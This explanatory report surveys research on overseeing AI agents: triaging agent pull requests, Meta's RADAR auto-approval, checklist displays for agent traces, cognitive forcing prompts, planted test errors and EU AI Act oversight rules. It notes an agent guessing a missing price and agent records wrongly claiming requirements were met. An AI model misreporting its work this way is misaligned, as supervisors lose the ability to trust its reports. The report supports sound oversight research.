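### Sorting work before anyone reads it

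Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict which agent-written changes would take the most effort to review. They measured effort by counting the reviews and comments on each of 33,707 pull requests from 2,807 public projects, and classed the top fifth as high-effort. Their model ranked pull requests when they were submitted, relying mostly on the size of the change.

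Maintainers who looked only at the 20% of pull requests the model ranked highest would find 69% of the high-effort ones. If 200 of 1,000 pull requests are high-effort, the model's top 200 would include 138 of them, while a random 200 would include about 40.

Given one high-effort and one low-effort pull request, the model ranked the high-effort one higher about 96% of the time. On projects it hadn't been trained on, it did so 83% of the time, compared with 65% for ranking by size alone. A team that adopts such a model should probably expect around 83% until it has trained the model on its own records.

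The number of comments is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. The code that makes a delete button erase past orders may be three lines long and attract no comments, so the model would rank it near the bottom. If past reviewers approved risky changes without comment, the model also learns that such changes need little review effort. Over a quarter of the pull requests were merged within a minute, too fast for anyone to have read much, so their developers had probably checked them elsewhere or not at all.

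Dao and colleagues suggest turning away large changes that come without a plan. This would save reviewers' time but could block large reorganisations that a project needs, so they propose exceptions for changes linked to a known issue. The model missed small changes that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't handle feedback. The researchers tested the model only on past data, so it isn't known how contributors would react to it. Some might split a large change into small ones to avoid the limit.

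Meta lets software approve some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. RADAR first excludes sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting. One model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, a language model reads the code, and automatic checks run before the change is merged. By default, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest risk scores qualify. The limit is looser for some kinds of automated change, but each kind needs a record of 60 days without an incident.

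RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. These ratios suggest that the risk scores work, but they don't show that software reviews as well as people do, because RADAR handles changes that already looked safe. To compare the two, Meta would have to send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers.

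Meta also relaxed one of its limits, from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half. Adams and colleagues report that safety held steady, but they give incident rates only for all the changes together, so the newly eligible ones could have been somewhat riskier. The time savings are uncertain too. They report that review took 35% less time than for human-reviewed changes and that the total time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible as written.

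Sorting could help reviewers notice errors as well as save them time, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. If 30 of 1,000 changes contain a serious error, and software approves 500 changes that include two of those 30, the error rate among the changes left for reviewers rises from 3% to 5.6%. But reviewers lose the easy changes that gave them a rest between hard ones, and they don't learn about the code they no longer see. Adams and colleagues consider this loss of knowledge acceptable for now, but say that may change as RADAR handles more of the work.

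Software can also sort the parts of a single change. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a tool that marks the regions a person should review and rates how serious each problem looks. Its evaluation used a benchmark of past changes, which can't show whether people who follow the marks catch more errors. Newman and colleagues warn that directing reviewers' attention may make them worse at finding defects on their own.

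### Moving checks to the author

Newman and colleagues also asked developers which changes to how their teams work had most eased the burden of review. The favourite was for authors to check their own work before submitting it, by hand or with an AI tool.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen others use it | Named it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
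| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made it that way | 36% | 26% |
| Authors wait until the change is ready, for example until it builds | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

The last column favours common strategies because people chose only from those they had encountered. Among people who had encountered each strategy, about 71% picked explaining the change, 65% picked self-review and 60% picked size limits, but only 35% picked extra people or hours. Size limits may therefore be more useful than their low position suggests.

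These are opinions, and the survey didn't measure whether any of the strategies reduced errors or review time. The case for self-review is still fairly good. If it takes an author 15 minutes and saves one reviewer 10, the team spends 5 more minutes overall, but that may be worthwhile when reviewers are the bottleneck. Authors who spend longer on each change also submit fewer changes, which further reduces the reviewers' load.

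Self-review is least useful for catching misunderstandings. A developer who forgot about past orders when she planned the delete button will probably forget them again when she checks it. Newman and colleagues recommend that developers put their changes through rounds of AI review before a person sees them, although reviewers who used AI themselves did not find it easier to keep up. An AI reviewer might flag the orders, but it may also lack the information that the accounts department needs them.

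### Clearer records of what an agent did

A supervisor who returns to a finished job has to work out from the agent's record whether the result is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this using Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

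In the first study, participants supervised three jobs at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Many participants found the record long and repetitive.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a text summary linked to evidence, they recognised 52%. With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made, they recognised 65%. The jobs differed between the summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention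 to the process.

The researchers then built a new display around the checklist, with links to the relevant parts of the record. In the third study, each participant judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| | Original display | New display |
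|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display. They were right slightly more often, but only because they stopped rejecting correct answers. They recognised wrong answers about 15% faster, though the study was so small that the true saving could be zero. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain because it is based on 11 judgements with each display.

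The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The researchers designed it this way because a real system would have to build its checklist from the same record. They also wrote the notes by hand, and software might write worse ones. A display like this could save time, but if a company relied on it to catch errors, its supervisors might be wrong just as often and more confident.

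### Making people think before they approve

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think about a decision before accepting an AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, found that these features made people less likely to rely on AI when they shouldn't, compared with only showing them explanations of its advice. But people tended to like and trust the more effective designs less. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need such prompts least.

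In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, which is closer to an agent's work than the single recommendations in the experiment above. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third did both. A fourth group was given neither instruction.

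People prompted to examine assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts. The difference was significant only against the group prompted to consider changes to the plan, so it doesn't show that examining assumptions is better than no prompt. The group that considered changes to the plan still rated its prompt as more helpful, which suggests that companies shouldn't choose prompts by asking users which they prefer.

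A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the odds of an accurate judgement were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. But it ranked all four groups in the opposite order to the raw figures, and it showed people as more accurate on the tasks with errors, where the raw figures show them as less accurate. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had accidentally counted wrong judgements as right ones. If so, the prompt more than doubled the odds of an accurate judgement. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the prompt.

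A commitment prompt might require a supervisor of coding agents to state what she thinks caused a fault before she sees the agent's repair. This would also give her practice in diagnosis. At three minutes per prompt, reviewing 20 changes a day would take an extra hour, and she may start typing the first thing that comes to mind, as Bainbridge's operators copied figures into a log without taking them in. The prompt is better reserved for changes where an error would be serious enough to justify a careful check.

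### Planting known errors

Airport security systems sometimes add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tell the screener whether she caught it. This makes targets less rare and shows how well screeners are searching.

Some laboratory evidence supports giving people short periods of searching with frequent targets and full feedback. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that these periods helped people stay readier to report targets afterwards, when targets were rare again. Several other ways of helping people notice rare targets failed. However, people who are readier to report a target also raise more false alarms.

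*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in agents' work. Supervisors who miss them would get a break, a different task or more training. The paper doesn't test this. Anthropic's use of a planted command showed that planted errors can measure how well people supervise, but it didn't show that planting them regularly improves supervision.

A team whose agents make two serious errors in 200 changes could add ten flawed changes to test its reviewers, which would raise the share of changes with an error from 1% to almost 6%. Reviewing the added changes would take over three hours at 20 minutes each. Ten changes are also too few to judge an individual, because someone who catches seven could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The team would do better to combine everyone's results.

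The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the fakes. The team must also make sure none of them reaches customers. The paper warns that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers who fear that might focus on finding the planted errors and neglect other problems.

### Returning the task to the person

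*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether doing a task by hand for a while makes people better at supervising the automation that usually does it. Participants monitored an automated engine display in a simulated cockpit while steering and managing fuel. For the first 40 minutes, everyone caught few of the automation's failures. Some participants then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they caught significantly more failures than participants who had not done the task by hand.

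This is reasonably good evidence that a short spell of manual work restores attention, at least in a simulator. We can conclude little from it about skill, because the experiment ended 40 minutes later and the task was easy. Doing her own reconciliations every Friday might well make an accountant more alert on Monday, but only a much longer study could show whether she was still a better accountant two years later.

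In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots maintain their skills by flying by hand when conditions were suitable, such as when their workload was low. The alert was advisory and didn't report a trial of the policy, but evidence that pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely gives the policy some support.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* likewise recommends that supervisors regularly do the task they oversee themselves, without AI. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned experienced AI users to regular practice without AI and then tested how well they supervised. Doctors in the colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues stopped using AI only so that the researchers could measure their performance without it.

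The more an agent speeds someone up, the more output they lose by practising without it. If a developer produces three times as much with agents and spends a tenth of her time working by hand, her output falls by about 7%. Her colleagues may also have to cover urgent work while she practises.

The benefit depends on what the developer practises. Many people who choose their own practice would pick small, pleasant jobs, which would do little to help them diagnose a strange failure. Training on the same few faults may not help much either, judging by the pilots Casner studied. A team could keep some real failures for people to investigate before they consult an agent, or replay old ones that the developer hasn't seen. Replaying old failures is safer than practising on a live outage, when an hour of unaided work could be very expensive.

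### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures should suit the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

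Many AI systems used in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing count as high-risk, with exceptions for some narrow tasks. So does AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but a coding agent or the travel booker's agent normally would not.

The requirements for high-risk systems haven't taken effect yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

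Article 14 mainly concerns the design of the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This offers some protection for skill, since an employer would find it hard to justify having someone who knows nothing about recruitment oversee a hiring agent. But neither article requires regular unaided practice or sets a minimum detection rate, so a recruiter who was competent when she started could stay in the role as her skill faded.

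Supervisors' time is less protected, because neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee. If an agent assesses 400 applicants a day and one recruiter spends eight hours checking its work, she has 72 seconds for each applicant. A regulator or court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to read an application, but the text contains no such requirement.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly criticises governance frameworks for describing what overseers must be able to do but saying little about whether they realistically can. It recommends that companies choose overseers who don't benefit from approving the output, and drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. An employer could assign a qualified recruiter, give her a stop button and still judge her by how quickly she fills vacancies. To find out whether her oversight works,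 the employer would need to record how long she spends on each application and how many planted mistakes she catches. Neither article specifically requires either measurement.
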